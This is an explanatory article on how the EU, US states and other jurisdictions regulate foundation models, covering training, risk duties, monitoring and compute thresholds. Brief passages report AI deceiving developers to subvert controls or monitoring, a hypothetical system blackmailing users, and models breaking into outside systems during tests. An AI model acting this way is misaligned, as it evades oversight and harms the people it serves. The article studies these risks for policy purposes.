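# Extra monitoring requirements for foundation models in national AI governance

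## Foundation models and the regulation that preceded them

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad body of data and that its developer or others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Since 2023, several governments have required developers of such models to keep technical records, assess severe risks before release, protect the models from theft and report serious accidents. These requirements add to the rules that already apply to banks, hospitals and employers that use AI.

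Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence coined the term "foundation model" in 2021, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat that definition word for word. All three statutes then single out "frontier models", the foundation models that took the most computation to train. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what the American statutes call a foundation model.

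### Training and adaptation

A language model, the most common kind of foundation model, is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, which is why so many security rules concern the weights.

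Training starts with random weights. Software feeds the model a passage from the training data, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next word, and computes the error as −log *p*. The error is close to zero if *p* is near one and large if *p* is near zero. The software then works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. Over trillions of words, these adjustments give the model abilities in medicine, law, programming and small talk, because the text covers all of them. Developers don't program these abilities individually, and they find out what a new model can do largely by testing it.

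At this stage the model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so the developer trains it further. In fine-tuning, the developer repeats much the same procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Other companies can adapt the model again. An insurer might, for example, fine-tune it on old claims. More often a company leaves the weights alone and sends written instructions and documents with each request.

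One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the total FLOP of a training run measures how much computation went into the model. Some policy papers confuse this count with FLOPS, the number of operations a computer performs per second. Several laws use the total to decide which models they cover, and the American statutes also count the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

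### From developer to user

Most people encounter a foundation model through a chain of companies. Suppose a developer trains a model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. A software firm uses the API to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a retailer buys the tool for its personnel department. The software firm and the retailer are both downstream companies, and neither holds the model's weights. The applicants may not know that a model was involved.

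In practice, a developer may also own the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, so the chain has only two links. Kutterer observes that such direct services complicated the older picture of AI as a component that one company supplies to another. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, about two months after its launch. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and then cannot see or stop most of what people do with the model. A developer may also use a model internally for months before any customer uses it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such internal use.

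The parties in the chain also know different things. In the example, only the developer knows what went into the training data and how the model did in tests, while only the retailer knows that the tool is now ranking applicants for a job it was never meant for.

### Regulation by use

Until about 2023, governments that regulated AI did so almost entirely according to what people used it for.

The simplest way to do this requires no AI law. A medical regulator reviews diagnostic software as it reviews other medical devices, and a banking supervisor holds a lender to the same credit rules whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. These sectoral regulators know their fields and already have powers to inspect and fine. They can also act against the developer of a foundation model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had collected personal data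 unlawfully. But the authority's remit covered only personal data. It could not act on the risk that the same model might help somebody write malicious software, and no other Italian regulator was clearly responsible for that risk.

The other way is a general law that ranks uses by risk. The European Commission proposed one in April 2021, the first draft of what became the AI Act. It would have banned a handful of uses, placed strict requirements on high-risk ones, asked for disclosure in certain lower-risk cases, such as when people talk to a chatbot, and left all other uses unrestricted. The Commission estimated that no more than 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk, which Kutterer reads as an answer to critics who feared overregulation.

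The design came from European product safety law, which makes the manufacturer responsible for the finished product. The provider of the AI system took the manufacturer's place, which in the recruitment example was the software firm. Because recruitment was on the Commission's high-risk list, the firm would have had to manage risks, document the tool and make human oversight possible. The developer of the underlying model would have had very few obligations. A recital, part of the explanatory preamble, listed suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that should cooperate "as appropriate". If the same model had also powered a chatbot that writes birthday poems, the chatbot's provider would only have had to disclose that it was a machine.

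This was less careless than it may now look. Kutterer explains that the Commission had in mind narrow models, trained for one job such as sorting images, and expected the maker of a high-risk system to get the necessary information from its suppliers. A company that orders a component for a known purpose can usually get it.

The assumption lasted well into the negotiations that followed. The EU's member states negotiate in the Council, whose chair rotates every six months. Under Slovenia's chairmanship in 2021, the draft explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France then added a chapter on it, and in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, the Council adopted a position that extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI but left the details for later. These duties still depended on high-risk use, and Kutterer points out that a developer could escape them by forbidding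 such uses in its terms of service. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and asked for duties on foundation models themselves. On 8 December 2023 the negotiators agreed on documentation duties for every general-purpose model and additional duties for those that pose "systemic risk".

Kutterer leaves open whether this broke with the risk-based approach or merely added a category to it. Either way, the Act still regulates AI by use, through its high-risk rules. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 gave companies more time to prepare for those rules, while the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. These duties, which negotiators added late, therefore apply before most of the rules they were added to.

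### Four meanings of "monitoring"

In this field, "monitoring" refers to at least four activities. A government can require or carry out any one of them without the others, so it helps to distinguish them.

A developer monitors its own model by testing it before release, looking for misuse afterwards and checking what it does when the developer's own staff use it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how they would handle a model that got around their oversight. The statute uses "monitoring" in this sense when it lists reportable incidents, which include certain cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert "the controls or monitoring". The logs and most of the test results stay with the company.

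**A developer reports to the state.** Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a portal that California's Office of Emergency Services runs for reports of critical safety incidents and for the summaries on internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents there. The state mostly learns about incidents that the developer has noticed and judged to fit the legal definition. Reports from other sources can fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with model providers, and a separate one for downstream companies that suspect a model provider of an infringement.

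Under some monitoring arrangements, government staff run the evaluations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before public release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Such tests give officials evidence directly rather than through the developer. Tests that rest on agreements cover only the models that companies choose to submit.

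When the state monitors the whole field, it tries to establish which companies are close to the frontier, what the newest models can do in general, and whether the law still covers the right ones. California's legislators cited a need in SB 53 to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to alert policymakers to serious risks. The EU has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to support its enforcers. From 2028, a new state office in New York must publish an annual report with anonymised incident data and any changes it recommends to the law. Much of that report will depend on what developers file, so a weak reporting duty would also leave the state knowing less about the field.

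Audits do not fit neatly into any of the four. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. The audit is a check on the developer's own monitoring, and the act does not require the auditor to test the model. The developer pays for the audit but may not make the fee depend on the result.

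### The main regimes in December 2026

The regimes differ more in legal force than in content. CSIS compared nine American, European and industry frameworks up to June 2026, a mix of statutes, bills and promises. It found the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

The EU has the oldest binding rules in that group. According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties only since August 2026. The duties apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

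At the federal level, the United States relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stressed that the order does not compel companies to share information about their newest models. In late September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

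The binding American rules come from three states: California, New York and Illinois. New York's act was at first rather different from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Illinois enacted its law in July. Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, since developers operate nationwide, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork. "National standard" is the better description of which models the laws cover, because the definitions are identical, but the laws differ on audits and on the deadlines for incident reports.

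Britain has no statute on foundation models, and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests them by agreement with the companies. South Korea has a single act that both supports its AI industry and imposes duties on AI companies. China's main rules apply to generative AI services that companies offer to the public, so they regulate developers mainly through their products.

| Jurisdiction | Legal force | Responsible body | Date of application |
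|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding regulation (AI Act) | AI Office of the European Commission | Model duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| United States, federal | Voluntary (executive order, company accord) | No regulator; CAISI tests models | Order 2 June 2026; accord 29 September 2026 |
| California | Binding statute (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
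| New York | Binding statute (RAISE Act) | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Binding statute (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| United Kingdom | No statute on models; voluntary testing | UK AISI, without regulatory powers | None; institute founded November 2023 |
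| South Korea | Binding statute (AI Basic Act) | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 |
| China | Binding administrative rules (Interim Measures on generative AI services) | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | 15 August 2023 |

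## Why some laws regulate the model as well as its uses

The model duties in the EU, California, New York and Illinois apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model. Lawmakers and scholars have given several reasons for this. The reasons do not all support the same duties, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

### What only the developer knows

A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model has to answer for the whole tool, including the model. According to *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 essay on the OECD's AI policy website, the Commission's first draft of the AI Act would have made the firm fully accountable for flaws in training data and design choices it had never seen, and exposed it to fines of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

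The argument for placing duties on developers assumes that a proper assessment requires facts about the training data and the developer's own tests, and that customers cannot get those facts unless the law compels the developer to share them. The second assumption is plausible when a small firm buys from a very large one. The first is only partly true, because outsiders can learn a great deal by sending a model questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models largely from their answers. But such tests seldom show why a model errs, and a customer who knows nothing about the training data hardly knows where to look. The OECD essay gives GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI knew that English dominated the model's training data, whereas a customer would have had to discover the weaker languages one at a time.

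Developers also know less about their models than the argument implies. Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) said that researchers lacked a clear understanding of how foundation models work, when they fail and what they can do. Requiring developers only to hand over existing information would therefore achieve little, which is a reason to make them run tests as well.

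Kutterer points out that a firm buying a narrow model, made for one task, can also inherit bias from the training data, but the AI Act leaves that firm to get the information it needs by contract. Kutterer finds it unclear why the Act treats narrow models differently from foundation models. Perhaps the reason is that a firm ordering a model for a stated task can at least ask for evidence about that task.

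### One defect in three sectors

Suppose a widely used model makes mistakes about people who have two family names, as most people in Spain do. When it summarises a long file, it sometimes treats the second name as a different person and leaves out whatever the file records under it. Nobody at the developer has noticed. A bank uses the model to condense credit histories, a hospital to summarise patient records, and a recruiter to rank CVs.

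At the bank, some applicants now appear to have short credit histories, and loan officers turn a few more of them down. If the banking supervisor looks into it, it sees a slightly cautious lender and asks about the bank's own procedures. At the hospital, a summary omits a penicillin allergy and a nurse catches the mistake. The medical regulator gets one report of a near miss with one product. The recruiter's clients interview fewer people with Spanish names, and after some months an equality body receives a discrimination complaint. The body examines the ranking tool and finds no instruction to consider names or ethnicity.

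These authorities have made no mistakes, but they have no reason to contact one another and may not know that the three products run on the same model. If the banking supervisor ordered the bank to stop using its tool, the hospital and the recruiter would keep using theirs. The developer could have found the fault if it had thought to run the same files with one surname and with two. It could also repair the fault for every customer who uses the model through its API.

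Rules for users would address some of this. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital or bank that uses a high-risk system must provide human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if it poses a risk (Teichmann, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026). Teichmann explains that the Act divides duties partly according to what each party controls. The hospital decides whether a nurse checks the summary, while the developer decides what goes into the training data. But some sectoral rules fit foundation models poorly. According to *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's general framework for AI software does not fully account for models that users can prompt or fine-tune for many tasks.

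The example does not justify supervising only the developer. If the fault appeared only with this hospital's unusual record format, the developer's tests would probably miss it, but the hospital's own trial might catch it.

Some evidence, mostly from hiring, shows how a shared supplier affects people across organisations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Across all applications, no racial group's selection rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's, the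 usual American warning threshold, but about a tenth of the individual positions showed an adverse impact on Black applicants. An official who saw only the totals would have missed a problem that single employers could have found.

The pymetrics models were small classifiers that scored applicants on online games, so they show the effects a common supplier can have, but not those of a foundation model. Kim and colleagues tested language models directly. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A bank that switches suppliers to escape a flaw may therefore find the same flaw in the new supplier's model.

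Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 percent (0.75 to the power of 20) if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random. That comparison needs care because all the firms used the same job description, and 20 perfect judges would have turned away the same 75 percent. Agreement is harmful only where the firms agree on a mistake. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examines one such mistake, bias that several language models share, and finds that it leads to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring. It also cites a large field experiment in which discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between employers, so a person whom one employer treated unfairly had a better chance with another.

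Some scholars think the worry about shared models is overblown. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a single algorithm raises the risk that a person will be excluded everywhere. They take more seriously the objection that a variety of algorithms makes better use of information. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models a hiring market and finds that the loss to overall welfare is not grave. These papers weaken the claim that shared models are bad for society as a whole. They do much less to weaken the narrower claim that regulators need, that a flaw with one source is easier to find and repair there.

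### Uses that nobody can list

European product safety law starts from a product's intended purpose, which works for products like toasters. *A law for foundation models* points out that a foundation model has no such purpose when it leaves the developer, and compares it to digital plasticine. Regulators can list risky uses instead, but users will find new ones, and a model's abilities may surprise even its developer.

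A legislature could respond by drawing the list very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, illustrate the result with a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking or other services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

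Laws that regulate the model still need a list of dangers to test for, because developers cannot test for everything. But a list of severe dangers can be much shorter than a list of uses. It might include help with biological weapons, for example, whatever the user's job or stated purpose.

### Dangers outside every sector

A sectoral regulator works through the companies it supervises. It can fine a bank or withdraw a device from hospitals, but it doesn't supervise a criminal who uses a model to write malicious software or someone who wants help making a pathogen. Criminal law covers both, but usually after the damage is done and only if the police can find the person. The developer can test whether the model is able to help with such tasks and add safeguards before releasing it.

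Loss of control is even further outside any sectoral regulator's remit. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model's tendency to deceive people would probably arise during training, when no user is present. Users would struggle to detect it and might be its victims, for instance if a system blackmailed them, so it would make no sense to require them to manage the risk.

When the EU wrote its rules, it was much less clear how real these dangers were. Kutterer reviewed the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 in 2023 and noted that OpenAI had already seen most of them in smaller models. The new one concerned the model's interaction with other systems, and self-replication was still hypothetical. By 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, with no customer involved. This argument is therefore stronger now than when the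 EU accepted it. It is also the best reason to require tests and security before release, which the need for better documentation alone would not justify.

### The number of developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, puts the cost of training the most computationally intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Caputo (2025) explains that these conditions appealed to regulators because they could see who was buying the necessary resources, roughly predict how capable the next model would be, and place the burden on large companies that could bear it. Kutterer adds that the EU's model rules bind a few companies and benefit all those that build on their models.

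Checking the developer saves work only if it replaces some of the checks that each customer would otherwise repeat. It reduces the number of inspections more than their difficulty, since officials still need scarce expertise to judge a frontier model. The whole argument also depends on frontier training remaining expensive. Caputo saw increasing evidence that developers were moving away from simply making the initial training run larger, which would make their next steps harder to predict. If small companies could one day train dangerous models cheaply, supervision of the few largest would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for that case.

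### How the model rules entered the AI Act

Most of these arguments came up in the European debate of 2021 to 2023. The Commission's draft had treated models as components, and the Council later proposed duties that depended on high-risk use. In June 2023 Parliament added Article 28b, with nine duties for foundation model developers. Developers would have had to identify foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test the model's performance and security, and document it so that downstream companies understood what they were building on. The OECD essay illustrates the intended effect with a hiring example. OpenAI would have documented GPT-4, a European firm would have built a personnel tool on it and met the high-risk rules, and a city using the tool would have assessed its effect on fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could then have asked the city for an explanation.

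The essay praised this division of labour but criticised the article for putting the same duties on a start-up as on OpenAI. It proposed singling out "systemic" models, much as the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly EU users.

According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), Parliament, Council and Commission seemed close to agreeing on tiers of duties for foundation models on 24 October 2023. The talks broke down on 10 November because larger member states wanted to withdraw the tiered approach. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* names France and Germany as the leaders of these states. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP that when he left the room, he would have put the chance of success at 10 percent at most.

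Eight days later, Germany, France and Italy (2023) set out the alternative in a joint paper. They argued that the risks of AI "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation*, developers would have published model cards, short documents on how a model works and what its limits are, and a governance body could have helped to check them. There would have been no sanctions at first, so it is unclear what would have made this self-regulation mandatory.

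As Fortune (2023) explained, the law would then have covered ChatGPT when used in high-risk applications, but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Fortune also pointed to the interests of two companies, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* recounts that Mistral's cofounder Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led its lobbying and had warned that the Act could kill the company. These interests help explain the timing of the paper, but they do not settle whether its argument was right.

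By the end of November the Commission had drafted a compromise between this position and Parliament's, according to the German AI Association (2023). The agreement of 8 December included both the binding duties that Parliament wanted and a code of practice, which the three governments wanted. Developers could follow the code to show that they met the duties, and developers of systemic-risk models who did not follow it would have to show compliance in another way. Kutterer compares the two tiers to the Digital Services Act, the precedent that the OECD essay had recommended. The three governments also got something like the period without sanctions they had wanted, because the AI Office could not enforce the model duties during the first year they applied.

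### Does harm depend on use?

The central claim of the three governments' paper deserves an answer separate from the lobbying. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a foundation model to a Swiss army knife, whose dangers depend on how its owner uses it. An error rate that hardly matters in a birthday poem may be intolerable in a prescription, and no test of the model alone can show which one a customer wants.

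A related argument is that the law regulates no other product at this level. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* replies that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their technology, which shows that a model can be a product, but not that it is a dangerous one. The surname example is a better reply. All the harm there occurs in use, at the bank, the hospital and the recruiter, but its cause lies in the model, where none of the three can repair it. The place where harm occurs is therefore not always where it is easiest to prevent. The objection is still a good reason to keep general model duties light, to reserve heavier ones for severe risks that do not depend on one sector, and to leave the prescription to the medical regulator.

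### Small and open-weight developers

Compliance costs are a heavier burden for a company with 50 employees than for Google. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers. The usual remedy is to confine the stricter duties to the most capable models, and CSET notes that a rule aimed at the costliest training runs exempts smaller developers automatically. Any such exemption relies on an imperfect measure of capability. Regulating only the uses of a model also burdens small companies, because it makes downstream firms, many of them start-ups, answer for a model they cannot inspect.

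Open-weight developers have a different complaint, which is that a duty to monitor and correct a model makes little sense once they have given up control of it. Teichmann accepts this and cites the loss of control to explain why the AI Act has lighter documentation rules for open models. How open a model must be to qualify is still unclear, and a generous reading could exempt very powerful models. But the loss of control also makes testing before release more important, because a company that publishes weights can't fix a dangerous flaw later, as it could if it sold access through an API. Lighter duties after release are therefore compatible with strict testing beforehand, at least for the most capable open models.

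### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Crum think that most of the usual kinds of regulation fail for foundation models because the models have so many functions. A prescriptive rule tells a company exactly what to do, but a precaution that suits a medical assistant may be useless in a coding tool. Performance standards leave the method open and fix the result, such as a maximum rate of error, but a model with thousands of uses has no single result to measure. Liability makes the company pay after an injury, but in the surname example, a patient would have to trace a missing allergy from the hospital through a software firm to the developer.

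Their preferred solution is management-based regulation, in which the law requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them, follow the plan and revise it as it learns more. Officials then check the plan and the records. Food safety law works this way in many countries. A processor has to find the points where contamination could occur, set controls there and document them. The safety frameworks published under SB 53 are also a form of management-based regulation.

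The weakness of this method is that the supervised company largely decides what good management is. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, asserts that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI is campaigning for stricter rules, but its second point describes a real gap. If a law punishes a company for breaking its plan but doesn't require the plan to be adequate, the company has a reason to promise little.

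In *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, Gaske (2023) argues that regulators can have only two of three things: innovation, less systemic risk and clear rules. Since governments and companies will insist on innovation, Gaske would accept some vagueness in the rules to reduce systemic risk. Instead of following detailed rules, developers would face liability on a sliding scale for injuries that known and practicable technology could have prevented. Coglianese and Crum have less faith in liability, and the difficulty of tracing a harm to its source supports their view. Yet the prospect of a lawsuit would give developers a reason to write serious plans, so liability and planning could well work together.

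### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that frontier AI needs its own rules but think they should apply to companies rather than models. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, so it is often unclear when a new model begins. Technical thresholds also go out of date as methods change. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a law covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using. It would also report major decisions in between, so nobody would need to decide whether an update counted as a new model.

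Several risks support their case because they don't lie within any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might own one model that can act skilfully by itself but knows nothing about dangerous pathogens, and a weaker one that does. Both models could pass separate tests that miss what they can do together.

One argument compares frontier AI to banking rather than to pharmaceuticals. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because its manufacturer changes a procedure, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. The comparison with banking is convincing for models that a developer runs on its own computers and updates often. Published weights are more like the drug, because nothing the developer does afterwards alters the copies people have already downloaded.

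Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that with so few firms involved, any such split would be obvious. They are less sure about cheap but dangerous models from companies that spend too little to qualify. A rule based on company spending would miss these models, though a compute threshold might too.

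The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves describe a hybrid in which training a sufficiently large model brings a company under the law, and its duties then extend to its other risky activities. SB 53 already does some of this, since it defines frontier models but its reporting duties also cover internal use. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare would go further and subject every frontier developer to the legally binding rules of an industry body supervised by a federal agency.

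## How laws decide which models are covered

A law that puts extra duties on the most capable models needs a test for identifying them, preferably one that developers can apply before training begins. Legislators in the EU, South Korea and three American states all started with the amount of computation used in training, but they set different thresholds and attached different conditions.

### Estimating training computation

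For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, because the model multiplies each weight by some value and adds the result to a sum. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to show whether a model is above or below a legal threshold.

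Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model with 400 billion parameters and the same amount of text needs nearly six times as much:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Both are close in size to models Meta released in 2024. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the larger model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the smaller model's.

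An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can check this result by making a fair guess at the total. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and keeps them busy at 40 percent of that rate. It performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and needs about 104 days to reach 3.6 × 10^25.

### Three thresholds

The EU has the lowest threshold. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can perform, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a threshold for training compute. A model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). A chess program is not covered, however much compute was used to train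 it, because it does none of these things. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

An earlier working paper had proposed 10^22, according to a comparison of the two texts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Even the higher figure covers some models small enough to run on certain phones. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines give eight examples with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which were trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

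EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which subjects its developer to heavier duties. Above that threshold, developers who publish their weights also lose their exemption from some documentation rules. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP.

| Threshold | Legal effect | 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 400 billion parameters, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
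|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU guidelines) | General-purpose AI model | Covered, at 63 times the line | Covered, at 360 times the line |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | Presumption of systemic risk | Not presumed, at 63 percent of the line | Presumed, at 3.6 times the line |
| 10^26 (three US states) | Frontier model | Not covered, at 6 percent of the line | Not covered, at 36 percent of the line |

The larger model is thus subject to the EU's strictest requirements but to none under the American statutes. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP.

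Estimates of how many models exceed each threshold are rough, because developers of leading models seldom publish the figures used in the formula. Epoch AI, a research institute, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and the number must be much higher now. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts the number above the American threshold of 10^26 at a handful today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, the models above 10^26 will soon no longer be a small group.

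### Classification in the European Union

The legal test in the EU is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, gives two ways for a model to qualify. The first is for suitable technical tools and benchmarks to show that it has such capabilities. Computation serves only as evidence of them, and the law presumes that a model has them above 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

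Suppose a company plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model and sell access to it in Europe. The company must start by notifying the Commission. The rule, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires it to do this without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. Since the company can do the multiplication while planning the run, the two weeks may be over before training begins.

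With its notification, the company can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is above the threshold but, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. For example, it might show that the model performs much worse than the leading models in tests. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

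More developers may use this route than the word "exceptionally" implies. The threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, but high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models. As those improve, more models will exceed the threshold while being well behind the frontier, and their developers will have a reasonable case.

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported, it may designate the model itself. It can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. Under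 the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore end up in the stricter category if enough European companies built on it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, said that models below the threshold might pose systemic risk through their reach, scalability or scaffolding. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through long tasks.

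A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

### Companies that modify a model

Most European companies adapt other people's models rather than train their own. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the old one. A change is normally presumed significant if it uses more than a third of the original training computation.

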